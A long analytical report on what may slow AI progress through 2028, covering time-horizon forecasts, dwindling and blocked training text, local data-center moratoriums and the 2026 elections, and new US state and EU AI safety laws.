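| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | The same, with slowdown | Doubling every 7 months | The same, with slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | September 2027 | September 2027 | June 2028 | November 2028 |
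| One year | Autumn 2028 | Mid 2029 | Mid 2030 | Early 2033 |

On the fast trend, AI reaches one-month tasks before the slowdown starts, and the four-year delay in the original forecast disappears. Other forecasts have also moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and by August it was November 2027. A slowdown in 2028 would have considerably delayed the late 2029 date but would not affect the November 2027 one.

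The margin is small, though. Naam found a 33-fold gap at 80% success between inferred horizons and OpenAI's internal figure. If that gap also applies at 50%, the forecast date for one-month tasks moves to about March 2029 even on the fast trend, and the same slowdown then adds another 14 months.

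## Limits on training data

Cunningham and colleagues list data as one of five possible bottlenecks for automated AI research, and Lifland gave it as a reason for moving his forecast later. One concern is that developers will run out of human writing to train on. A second is that AI's success shrinks or spoils the supply, because website owners block AI companies, people stop posting answers online, and AI-written text mixes with human writing. Only the second is a feedback effect, since a fixed stock of text would limit developers even if nobody reacted to AI.

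### The stock of human text

A language model starts its training by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The amount of text needed grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the compute used for training. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with data up to 2024) estimates when developers would need all existing public text.

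"Will We Run Out of Data?" estimates how much text is on the indexed web. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text on each, and a token, the word fragment that models read, is roughly four bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, the paper estimates a total of about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Filtering experiments suggest that only 10% to 40% of web text is worth training on. But a model can learn from the same text more than once, which makes the good text as useful as three to five times as much text used once. These two corrections nearly cancel out, leaving an effective supply of about 400 trillion tokens.

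The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, after growing about 2.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, they would match the stock of available text, which is about 40 times larger, in a little over four years. The full projection also allows for slower growth in compute, and its median date is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. If developers train their models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, the date comes about a year earlier.

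Finding more text only slightly delays the date when developers run out, because demand grows so fast. Adding private posts and messages would bring the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, almost six times the public web. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the date by a year and a half, and they doubt that developers could lawfully use most of the private text.

Epoch AI was less worried about data in its 2024 study of limits on training runs. Counting images, audio and video, it estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, and it expected electricity and chips to run short before data did.

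The earliest date in the range has now arrived, and progress has sped up. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the text runs out when a training run reaches about 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ by 2025 and were growing fivefold a year. At that rate, they would reach the limit around 2029. It may come later, since developers now get more of their gains from training that doesn't use web text. GPT-5 beats GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Outsiders can't check how close the leading developers are to the limit, because the developers don't publish the size of their training sets.

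Running out of text is also milder than running out of chips, because training doesn't use text up and any number of developers can train models on the same page. A developer that reaches the limit still has all its text, but can't keep multiplying the amount.

### Websites that shut out AI crawlers

Developers gather web text with crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. In August 2023, OpenAI announced that its training crawler, GPTBot, would honour such requests, and within months website owners were adding them.

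Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) tracked the rules of 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training collections in *Consent in Crisis*, using archived monthly copies from 2016 to April 2024. The share of text from sites that completely barred at least one major AI crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. For the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year. Terms of service restricted the use of 45–55% of the text, but most crawlers ignore those terms.

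Later counts of sites that block AI crawlers cover different groups of sites, so they can't show whether blocking has kept growing. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million most visited websites and 3,668 news outlets. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker from the press standards body IPTC, covers about 500 publishers. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, from Zyte, a company that sells scraping tools, covers 11,100 popular sites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) covers a sample of 569 startups.

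| Sites | Date | Share barring GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| Million most visited | September 2025 | 10.6% |
| Thousand most visited | September 2025 | 25.2% |
| 3,668 news outlets | September 2025 | 34.2% |
| About 500 publishers | 2026 | 38.1% |
| 11,100 popular sites (blocks by name only) | September 2026 | 8.4% |
| 569 startups | October 2026 | 1.9% |

It is mainly publishers that block AI crawlers, because startups want crawlers to find them. Publishers with more reliable reporting are also more likely to block. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of outlets rated high for factual reporting barred GPTBot, compared with 4% of those rated low.

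The damage to training sets has been small so far. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled successive releases of FineWeb, a large public training set, and used a language model to score the text for educational quality. The share that scored well rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. The rise is only moderately reassuring, because the model might not mark down fluent AI-written text.

Blocking crawlers also doesn't remove text that developers already have. More than a fifth of the text collected before 2024 in FineWeb's educational subset came from sites that now block the same crawler. Developers can pay for newer text. Le Monde, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal have allowed OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while blocking others, and copyright suits give developers another reason to buy licences.

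If developers lost a quarter of all usable text, demand growing 2.4-fold a year would reach the limit only four months sooner. This estimate treats all text as equally useful, so it understates the effect of losing the best news reporting.

Refusing AI training is becoming easier, though. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) describes changes announced in August by Cloudflare, which delivers and protects many websites. Cloudflare will write a site's robots.txt file from the owner's settings, and it can enforce a refusal by blocking the crawler. Sites funded by advertising now refuse AI training by default. Companies that use one crawler for both search and training have to disclose more about it or lose access to sites that refuse training. In September, Cloudflare announced a shared approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets a site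 refuse training and still appear in search (*Have it both ways*, 2026), so owners who allowed training for fear of disappearing from search results now have less reason to.

### Questions that people no longer post

Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, has supplied training data for AI models. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared its weekly posts with those on four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two served Russian and Chinese programmers, who could not easily use ChatGPT, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time. Six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow's activity had fallen 25% relative to the other sites. Experts cut back about as much as beginners, and the votes that posts received barely changed, so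 the site was losing good posts as well as weak ones.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, give a reason to distrust published estimates of ChatGPT's effect on online help-seeking. They compared 26 advice communities on Reddit with 90 hobby communities, then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT could have had any effect. The method still found false effects as large as the published ones, because the communities diverge over time even without ChatGPT. At ChatGPT's actual release date, they could rule out any fall in advice-seeking larger than 3.4%.

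Stack Overflow's weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016. At that rate, the site would still have had around 35,000 posts a week in mid-2026, down from 60,000 in 2022. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* reports fewer than 1,500 questions in the whole month. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on a smaller site, for programmers of the Ethereum blockchain, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, but that its most experienced members had begun to leave before ChatGPT.

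In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied over two million Stack Overflow questions and used an AI model to grade a sample by difficulty. Within three years of ChatGPT's release, basic questions had fallen from 33% of the total to about 7%, while advanced ones had risen from 15% to 54%. The total has fallen by a much larger factor than the 3.6-fold rise in the advanced share, so the site must now get fewer hard questions as well. Losing public discussion of problems with newly released software hurts models more than losing another explanation of a Python loop.

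Many questions that people once posted on Stack Overflow now go to chatbots. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, the companies that run the chatbots own those conversations. This shrinks the public supply of training data and gives the leading developers a private supply. It slows academic groups and smaller companies more than it slows OpenAI, which also signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024.

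### Training on AI-written text

In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on text that an earlier model had written, trained another on that model's output, and repeated the process. The text became more uniform and less realistic with each generation, an effect called model collapse. A model's output leaves out some of the rare things in its training data. If a fact appears once in a million sentences, a sample of a hundred thousand will probably miss it, so the next model won't learn it.

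Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that the collapse came from discarding the human text. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, performance did not collapse. This is much closer to what developers do, since they keep their old data. Villalobos and colleagues also list mixing human and synthetic text as a way to reduce the problem.

The amount of AI-written text online is hard to measure. Ibrahim and Zaki ran detectors over 274,411 Reddit posts and found that the share written by AI had risen only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) tracks words that language models overuse on the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow. These words spread most on sites with a lot of code, and the same pattern appears more weakly among 9,573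 people who posted regularly both before and after ChatGPT's release. Developers therefore can't get purely human text just by relying on trusted authors. Older text avoids this problem, but new text needs filtering, which makes recent knowledge more expensive to collect.

### What developers used instead

The main substitute for more web text has been practice. A developer writes a task and a program that checks the answer, such as tests that code has to pass. The model attempts the task many times, and reinforcement learning makes the successful approaches more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero had already learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with the rules deciding who won. Compute and the number of good tasks people can write limit how much a model can practice, so this method eases the shortage of text but requires more chips.

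Synthetic text is easy to produce in bulk. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in 2024. A year of that output would nearly match all the high-quality text in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets. The value of synthetic text for training depends on whether the good answers can be separated from the bad. Villalobos and colleagues found mixed evidence for synthetic data in general, but much promise in mathematics, programming and games, where answers are easy to check.

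Developers also pay specialists to write and grade examples, which can fill particular gaps but can't replace the web. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Conversations with users cost much less, but they raise privacy problems, and a user's satisfaction is a poor test of whether an answer is right.

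Better algorithms may also reduce the need for data. Cunningham and colleagues cite research attributing most algorithmic progress to getting more out of each piece of data. If that is right, data may never become the bottleneck. But they also cite economists and AI researchers who expect a shortage of high-quality data to limit models.

### Where data still holds AI back

Both views can be right about different skills. The measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress all cover programming or mathematics. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most evidence that reasoning techniques help still came from those two fields, and that experts disagreed about whether the gains would carry over to other fields. Leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in long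 tasks. Han and colleagues add that models do worse in rare programming languages and in human languages with little written text.

For AI research, data is probably not the binding constraint now, because a program can check much of the work. A forecast that AI will automate coding by 2027 or 2028 therefore needs little adjustment for a shortage of text. The three feedbacks are also weak now, because developers keep the old text, buy some new text, and train models on tasks they create.

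The time-horizon trend may be a poor guide to when AI will do most economically valuable work, because it is measured mostly on software tasks, for which developers can make practice material most cheaply. Medicine and management, Tadepalli's examples of fields that need outside data, are also slow to supply it. It may take a year to learn whether a treatment worked or a new manager was a good choice, and adding chips doesn't shorten that wait.

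## Public opposition and local bans on data centers

Developers who train models through practice instead of on web text need more compute, and so more data centers. In the United States, local governments control land use, so most new sites need the consent of a town, township or county. In 2026, hundreds of these governments paused approvals.

### What people object to

*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of local pauses on new infrastructure, describes why large data centers fit badly into existing planning rules. Their cooling equipment and generators produce 75 to 85 decibels of continuous noise outdoors. A data center can use up to 50 times as much electricity per square foot as an ordinary commercial building, but a whole site may employ only 50 to 150 permanent staff. At public hearings, residents usually raise concerns about water, electricity bills, noise, property values,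 and the size of the tax breaks compared with the number of jobs. Residents of conservative rural areas worry more about farmland and water, while those in progressive cities worry more about the climate.

Opposition to local data centers seems to have grown quickly. In a September 2025 poll reported by Fortune (2025), 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, so at most 56% could have opposed one. In March 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten would oppose the construction of an AI data center near them, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. If the polls are comparable, opposition rose by at least 14 points in six months, but they may not be, because "welcome" and "oppose" invite different answers. In November, 76% of people polled by NBC News just after voting said they would oppose a new data center in their community, according to *Data centres lost 40 of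 41 US ballot votes as Democrats swept Texas* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by the website Live in the Future, only one in three Americans approved of the pace of data center construction, so opposition may extend beyond people who don't want one next door.

Residents complain that data centers bring few jobs, and some people fear that AI will take the jobs they have. In the Gallup poll, opponents of a data center cited water, quality of life and the cost of living, while others disliked AI in general, especially for its possible effect on the job market.

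### Counting the moratoriums

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) finds that most data center moratoriums pause approvals while officials write rules, rather than banning data centers outright. Montgomery County, Maryland, for example, put an 18-month pause on permits for sites that need at least 25 megawatts (S&P Global, 2026). A few places have gone further. Residents of Monterey Park, California, voted 86% to 14% in June 2026 to ban data centers permanently (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026). A data center proposed there would have used three times as much electricity as the rest of the city.

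No official body counts moratoriums, so most national figures come from Bommarito's survey. He used AI agents to search council websites, meeting minutes, state databases and news archives in all 50 states and gather about 4,400 documents. A language model picked out the relevant ones and extracted their terms, and he checked the records by hand. He counts legal instruments, such as ordinances and resolutions, so one county can appear more than once, but he leaves out extensions of the same pause. His inventory also includes proposals, as well as pauses on solar farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining.

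In April 2026, the inventory in Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026) held 222 instruments from 30 states, about 207 of which covered data centers. His companion website of the same name lists 148 of the 222 as in force, 24 as proposals, and 50 as expired, replaced or rescinded. Of the instruments with a recorded date, 59 came from 2025 and 130 from the first four months of 2026. Bommarito thinks he has probably missed small rural townships that don't publish their records online.

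The number then rose faster. His later data, used in Davis and Olson's *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026), show 173 new moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025. Davis and Olson put the number of local moratoriums at more than 300 by late October.

Other methods give higher counts. Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, counted 632 jurisdictions by September for GatherGov, a company that sells analysis of local government meetings. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech count of almost 40 in Georgia alone, where Bommarito had found 24 in April.

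CLOSUP's *Does jurisdiction have a moratorium* reports results from a University of Michigan survey of the state's local governments. The survey told officials that some places in Michigan were pausing large data centers, then asked about their own. Of the governments that answered, 39% had a moratorium and 33% were considering one. Michigan has more than 1,800 local governments, so if the answers represent all of them, about 700 had a moratorium, some 20 times Bommarito's April figure of 34. Officials already dealing with data centers may have been more likely to answer, but the published national counts are probably too low.

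### New York and New Mexico

On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause. According to Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?*, the order temporarily stops certain state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, which are very large sites usually run by a single cloud company. Two years earlier, she had been courting AI investment. Davis and Olson cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the pause has delayed nearly one gigawatt of data center capacity, about as much as the largest AI data center now in operation.

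Maine's legislature passed a data center moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it did not exempt a project already under way at a former mill, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). Her successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause.

Davis and Olson attribute delays at Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, to local opposition, permits and power supply. Oracle is the tenant, and much of the demand comes from OpenAI. Davis and Olson report that Oracle has taken steps to protect itself from the cost of the delays. The three causes are hard to separate because a developer without a grid connection has to generate its own power, which requires more permits, and opponents can contest each one.

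At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, $165 billion would pay for more than four gigawatts. One contested campus of that size could therefore matter more than New York's whole pause, but a count of moratoriums would not include it.

### How much construction the bans have delayed

SemiAnalysis, which tracks construction site by site, expects the industry to add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, a SemiAnalysis article by Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), describes this figure as global, though Davis and Olson present it as a US figure. The article forecasts 33.8 gigawatts for the 20 US states with the most new capacity, about three-quarters of it already under construction. *Datacenters 2027*, by Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), reports that more than 24 gigawatts are at an advanced stage worldwide.

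New York's delayed gigawatt is therefore about 2% of the global figure and 3% of the American one. Nationwide, SemiAnalysis estimated in September that about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in places with local restrictions, but that only 1.5 gigawatts faced a delay. Most of the rest already had legal protection or would not need the relevant approval until the pause ended. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives a higher figure of 2.3 gigawatts delayed, equal to 6% of the 38 gigawatts expected in 2027.

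These ratios depend on the forecast for total construction, which is in dispute. Brad Gerstner, of the investment firm Altimeter, thinks the industry will build only about 25 gigawatts in 2027. The gap between his guess and SemiAnalysis's forecast is about ten times the capacity the bans have held up. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a much lower count for 2025, with nearly six gigawatts opened, and 2.3 gigawatts would be more than a third of that. But AI power use worldwide is on course to grow by about 25 gigawatts in 2026, which fits the larger counts better.

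Counts of delayed capacity also leave out projects that developers abandon. In Howell Township, Michigan, the developer of a proposed $1 billion campus backed by Meta withdrew its request after the township paused approvals for six months. The counts also omit sites that companies never propose because they expect opposition.

### The November elections

In the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, 41 local measures in ten states concerned data centers, and voters sided against data centers in 40 of them. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that electricity costs and local control were among the main concerns. Ohio held 21 of the votes. In Piqua, where Meta plans a site of up to 1.4 gigawatts, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Such votes usually take place where opponents have already organised,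 so the results probably overstate opposition elsewhere.

The races for governor matter more for construction because states issue many of the permits. Democrats who had campaigned against the data center boom won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counted 12 states where the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for a pause. In Georgia, where household electricity bills were a campaign issue, Democrats also won control of the state utility commission for the first time since 1996.

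The most important result was in Texas, which has a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure, according to an estimate cited in Bickerton (2026), *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans*. Gina Hinojosa defeated the governor, Greg Abbott, after blaming him for the speed of data center construction. She has promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes protections covering water, electricity, air and property rights. She also wants developers to hire union labour and stop using confidentiality agreements.

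It is hard to say how much of this was about AI. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question asked about both together. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that statewide campaigns rarely turn on one issue and that many voters were worried about the cost of groceries and petrol. The industry's own campaign had little visible effect, though Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent millions through its network.

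### The capacity planned for 2028

The elections came too late to stop most of the sites due in 2027. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, and builders have not started on most of it. Texas accounts for close to 30%.

Abbott had already frozen data center permits at the state's environmental regulator on 21 September, in addition to his audit of grid connections. The freeze also covers on-site power, so a developer can no longer avoid waiting for a grid connection by installing its own turbines, as xAI did in Memphis. Barkin and colleagues think Abbott could reopen permitting soon after the audit report, which the grid operator aims to file on 10 December. The freeze would last about eight months if it continues until the legislature's session ends on 31 May 2027, and could last nearly a year if officials wait for new rules to take effect. Oregon has frozen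 air and water permits until July 2027.

Before the election, Barkin and colleagues calculated that about 30 gigawatts of the capacity planned for 2028 was in states where a candidate who wanted a pause was running. After the election, Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity, close to SemiAnalysis's worst case of 48% of the 2028 additions.

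We can convert such figures into lost time. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 2.6-fold a year, so the capacity added during a year is about 62% of the year-end total. Losing 6% of that added capacity would leave the total about 4% smaller, which is equivalent to two weeks of growth. The table repeats this calculation for larger losses. It assumes that every affected site opens a year late, that nobody builds a replacement elsewhere, and that the rest of the world loses the same share as the United States.

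| What opens a year late | Share of US additions that year | Setback to total compute |
|---|---|---|
| The 2.3 gigawatts held up by October 2026 | 6% of 2027 | About 2 weeks |
| Everything planned in Texas for 2028, about 18 gigawatts | Just under 30% of 2028 | About 2½ months |
| All 30 gigawatts in SemiAnalysis's worst case | 48% of 2028 | About 4½ months |

These assumptions overstate the loss in most respects. SemiAnalysis expects some Texas projects to absorb a short interruption, and other countries have not frozen their permits. But a moratorium of two or three years would cause a much larger loss than the table shows. The loss could also be uneven across frontier developers. The 6.4-gigawatt Nexus Hubbard site, under construction in Texas, will mostly serve Anthropic, so a delay there could set Anthropic back much more than the average loss in the table.

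### Lawsuits, detours and concessions

Developers have begun to sue over local bans. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes federal lawsuits that accuse cities and counties of deliberately targeting particular companies. In Michigan, the developers of a 100-megawatt project are suing the city of Gibraltar over its moratorium (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). In Georgia, a company is seeking $30 million from DeKalb County, alleging that the county promised for years that the company could build (WSB-TV, 2026, *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium*).

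The law favours towns in principle, but many of their moratoriums are badly drafted. American courts usually uphold a planning decision if reasonable people could disagree about it, and a temporary pause while a town writes rules easily passes that test. Developers have a better chance of overturning a moratorium if officials lacked the power to act or skipped a required step. Bommarito found that 59% of the moratoriums he analysed did not define what they prohibited, and fewer than one in four included the findings of fact that courts expect.

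Legal disputes over moratoriums have gone both ways so far. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge but left it free to sue again, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney declared a 12-month pause invalid less than two months after the county board passed it, which let a $5 billion project go forward, as Olsen (2026) reports in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*. Legal threats alone have made it harder for rural counties to slow construction, according to Arauz Peña (2026) in *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*. Bommarito puts the median length of a moratorium at one year, so many will expire before a court rules.

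A developer can also build somewhere else. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that demand for computing survives a local ban, so the ban only moves the site and its tax revenue elsewhere. The argument is convincing for a single town, and some states remain open to data centers. West Virginia has forbidden its cities to pass data center moratoriums, and Pennsylvania and Virginia do not allow local moratoriums. After the election, President Trump said he would work with states that want the projects, and the industry's Data Center Coalition said its members would keep building, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). Moving is harder when states with nearly half the planned capacity restrict building at once. The remaining states would have to find the power and construction crews, and a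 developer that moves loses its place in the grid queue.

Developers can often move faster by making concessions. Of the 20 candidates for governor whom SemiAnalysis followed, 11 wanted to impose conditions instead of a pause. Developers can pay for grid upgrades, redesign their cooling to use less water, or give households credits on their bills. Amazon and Google have started to drop the confidentiality agreements that kept residents from learning who was building. These concessions make compute more expensive, and so would the loss of tax breaks. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, projects that the Texas sales tax exemption for data centers will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion. According to Aton, companies now also have to monitor and lobby hundreds of local governments with different rules.

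### Does faster change provoke a stronger backlash?

Leicht predicted that the faster AI spreads, the more resistance it will meet. The timing of data center moratoriums fits this prediction, since they became common as construction accelerated. Bommarito traces each cluster of moratoriums to particular large proposals. In Michigan, developers were considering at least 16 sites by December 2025, and by April 2026 the state had 34 moratoriums, in force or proposed. Local governments reacted to the plans, often before construction began.

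Texas is an even better example of Leicht's claim that politicians would compete to answer public anger. Abbott ordered an audit and then froze permits, but still lost to a candidate who promised to go further. The president's support for the industry did not prevent this, because governors and county boards have their own powers.

The evidence on speed itself is weaker. Bommarito does not test what causes moratoriums, and speed is hard to separate from size when projects are sudden and enormous. Some Ohio towns voted for restrictions before anyone had proposed a site, because they had seen what happened in neighbouring towns, so moratoriums can spread faster than data centers. The number of moratoriums also depends on state law. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, but its local governments can't pass moratoriums, even where residents oppose data centers.

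Leicht compared the resistance to friction that grows in proportion to the load. About 22 times as many moratoriums passed in June as a year earlier, a far faster increase than in construction, but moratoriums have held up only a few percent of new capacity. One order from the governor of Texas put more capacity at risk than hundreds of local votes. Forecasters who want to include public opposition should therefore track the gigawatts waiting for a permit rather than the number of moratoriums.

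Local opposition also responds more to data center construction than to what AI can do. If models improved without new data centers, residents would have little reason to attend county hearings. Job losses could change this. Developers can spend money to address complaints about noise, water and bills, but a quieter cooling system does nothing for someone who opposes a data center because AI threatens their work. If layoffs make that group larger, officials will find it harder to lift a pause on construction, even after they finish the rules that the pause was meant to give them time to write.

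## Laws and regulators

A town council can slow AI only by refusing permission to build. Legislatures and national governments can also regulate developers, and in 2026 several did. Most of the new laws require documentation, which costs a large company little. But a letter from the US Commerce Department briefly took two leading models off the market without a vote by any legislature.

### Which input each kind of law affects

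A cap on training compute, which no country has, would limit AI progress most directly, because a developer at the cap could improve its models only through better algorithms and data. Pauses on data center permits also limit compute, but they apply to buildings and don't stop a company from using the chips it already has.

If developers need approval before they release a model, they can still train it and use it in their own research, so a short wait costs them little beyond some sales. A long wait would be more serious. Anthropic, for example, can pay for the compute it has ordered only if its revenue keeps multiplying, so a year without sales of its best model would soon force it to buy fewer chips.

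Audits and disclosure rules take up staff time, mostly that of lawyers and safety teams. They slow research only if they reveal something that alarms customers, voters or officials. Export controls on chips reduce the compute in countries that can't buy them, and controls on models reduce the developer's foreign revenue.

### The three state laws

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed similar laws. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model before releasing it.

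Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident, through weapons, unsupervised crime or escape from its developer's control.

The table sets these laws beside the main rules elsewhere.

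| Law | What it covers | Main requirement | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, developers above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same, but incident reports within 72 hours and registration with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
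| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US chip export controls | Chips above a set performance | Licence to sell to China | Twice the value of the sale, or prison |
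| China's draft controls | 23 AI technologies | Licence to export | Fines of up to five times the illegal gains |

The state fines are tiny for these companies. A $3 million fine is about three hours of revenue for a company that earns $9 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's rate in November 2025. Anthropic now spends $3 million on compute in about 40 minutes. A European fine of 3% of the same revenue would be $270 million, or about 11 days of sales. That is enough to influence a decision but not to stop a training run.

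The companies don't seem to find the state laws burdensome. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, and only five senators voted against it.

Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks could matter more than the fines. If a company has written that it will pause when a model reaches some danger level, a state's attorney general can now hold it to that promise. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts this as a strength of the three laws. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, so it may soon drop a promise that becomes burdensome. The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer followed its framework, but they won't decide whether it may release a model.

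Disclosure could also slow AI by increasing public opposition, but the laws limit this effect. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, so residents may never see them. All three states also require companies to send officials quarterly summaries of the risks from models used only internally, so officials could learn of an alarming model before the public does.

The laws' fixed compute thresholds cover more models as training compute grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 45 to 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations and 103 to 306 will exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵. A threshold set relative to the largest current model would capture about the same number each year. Fixed thresholds therefore create a balancing feedback, in which more compute brings more models under regulation, but it is weak because each additional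 model mostly means another report.

### How long the laws took

The lag from introduction to effect ranged from 11 to 22 months.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | In effect | Introduction to signing | Signing to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 9 months | 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 9½ months | 12½ months |
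| Illinois SB 315 | February 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 5 months | 6 months |

At the November pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon grows about eightfold in 11 months and seventyfold in 22.

Choosing the table's starting dates takes some judgement. Illinois legislators filed SB 315 in January 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* shows that the bill originally made only technical changes to a law on predatory loans. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) replaced the entire text on 11 May 2026. The table instead starts from a bill of the same name that preceded the new text, which BillTrack50's *AI Safety Measures Act* dates to 3 February 2026.

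Illinois was much faster, counted from the new text. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that both houses had passed the bill by 29 May, the House by 110 to 0, and that the governor signed it on 6 July. The bill took eight weeks from new text to signature, but it borrowed most of its wording from two other states and had the industry's support. Audits start only in January 2028, 18 months after the signature.

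California's lag would be longer if it included the state's first attempt, SB 1047, which was introduced in February 2024 and would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed it that September. Counting from that bill's introduction, California took 23 months to get a weaker law. New York's bill was also weakened. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $30 million and forbade companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that takes effect in January caps fines at $3 million and drops the ban. A forecaster who expects legislators to react to AI should therefore expect the reaction to be late and weakened.

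### Europe, chip controls and China

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Unlike American states, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, so the law could delay sales in Europe.

The best-known delay concerns a different part of the law, the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The rules govern what customers do with AI, so postponing them speeds up adoption but hardly affects training.

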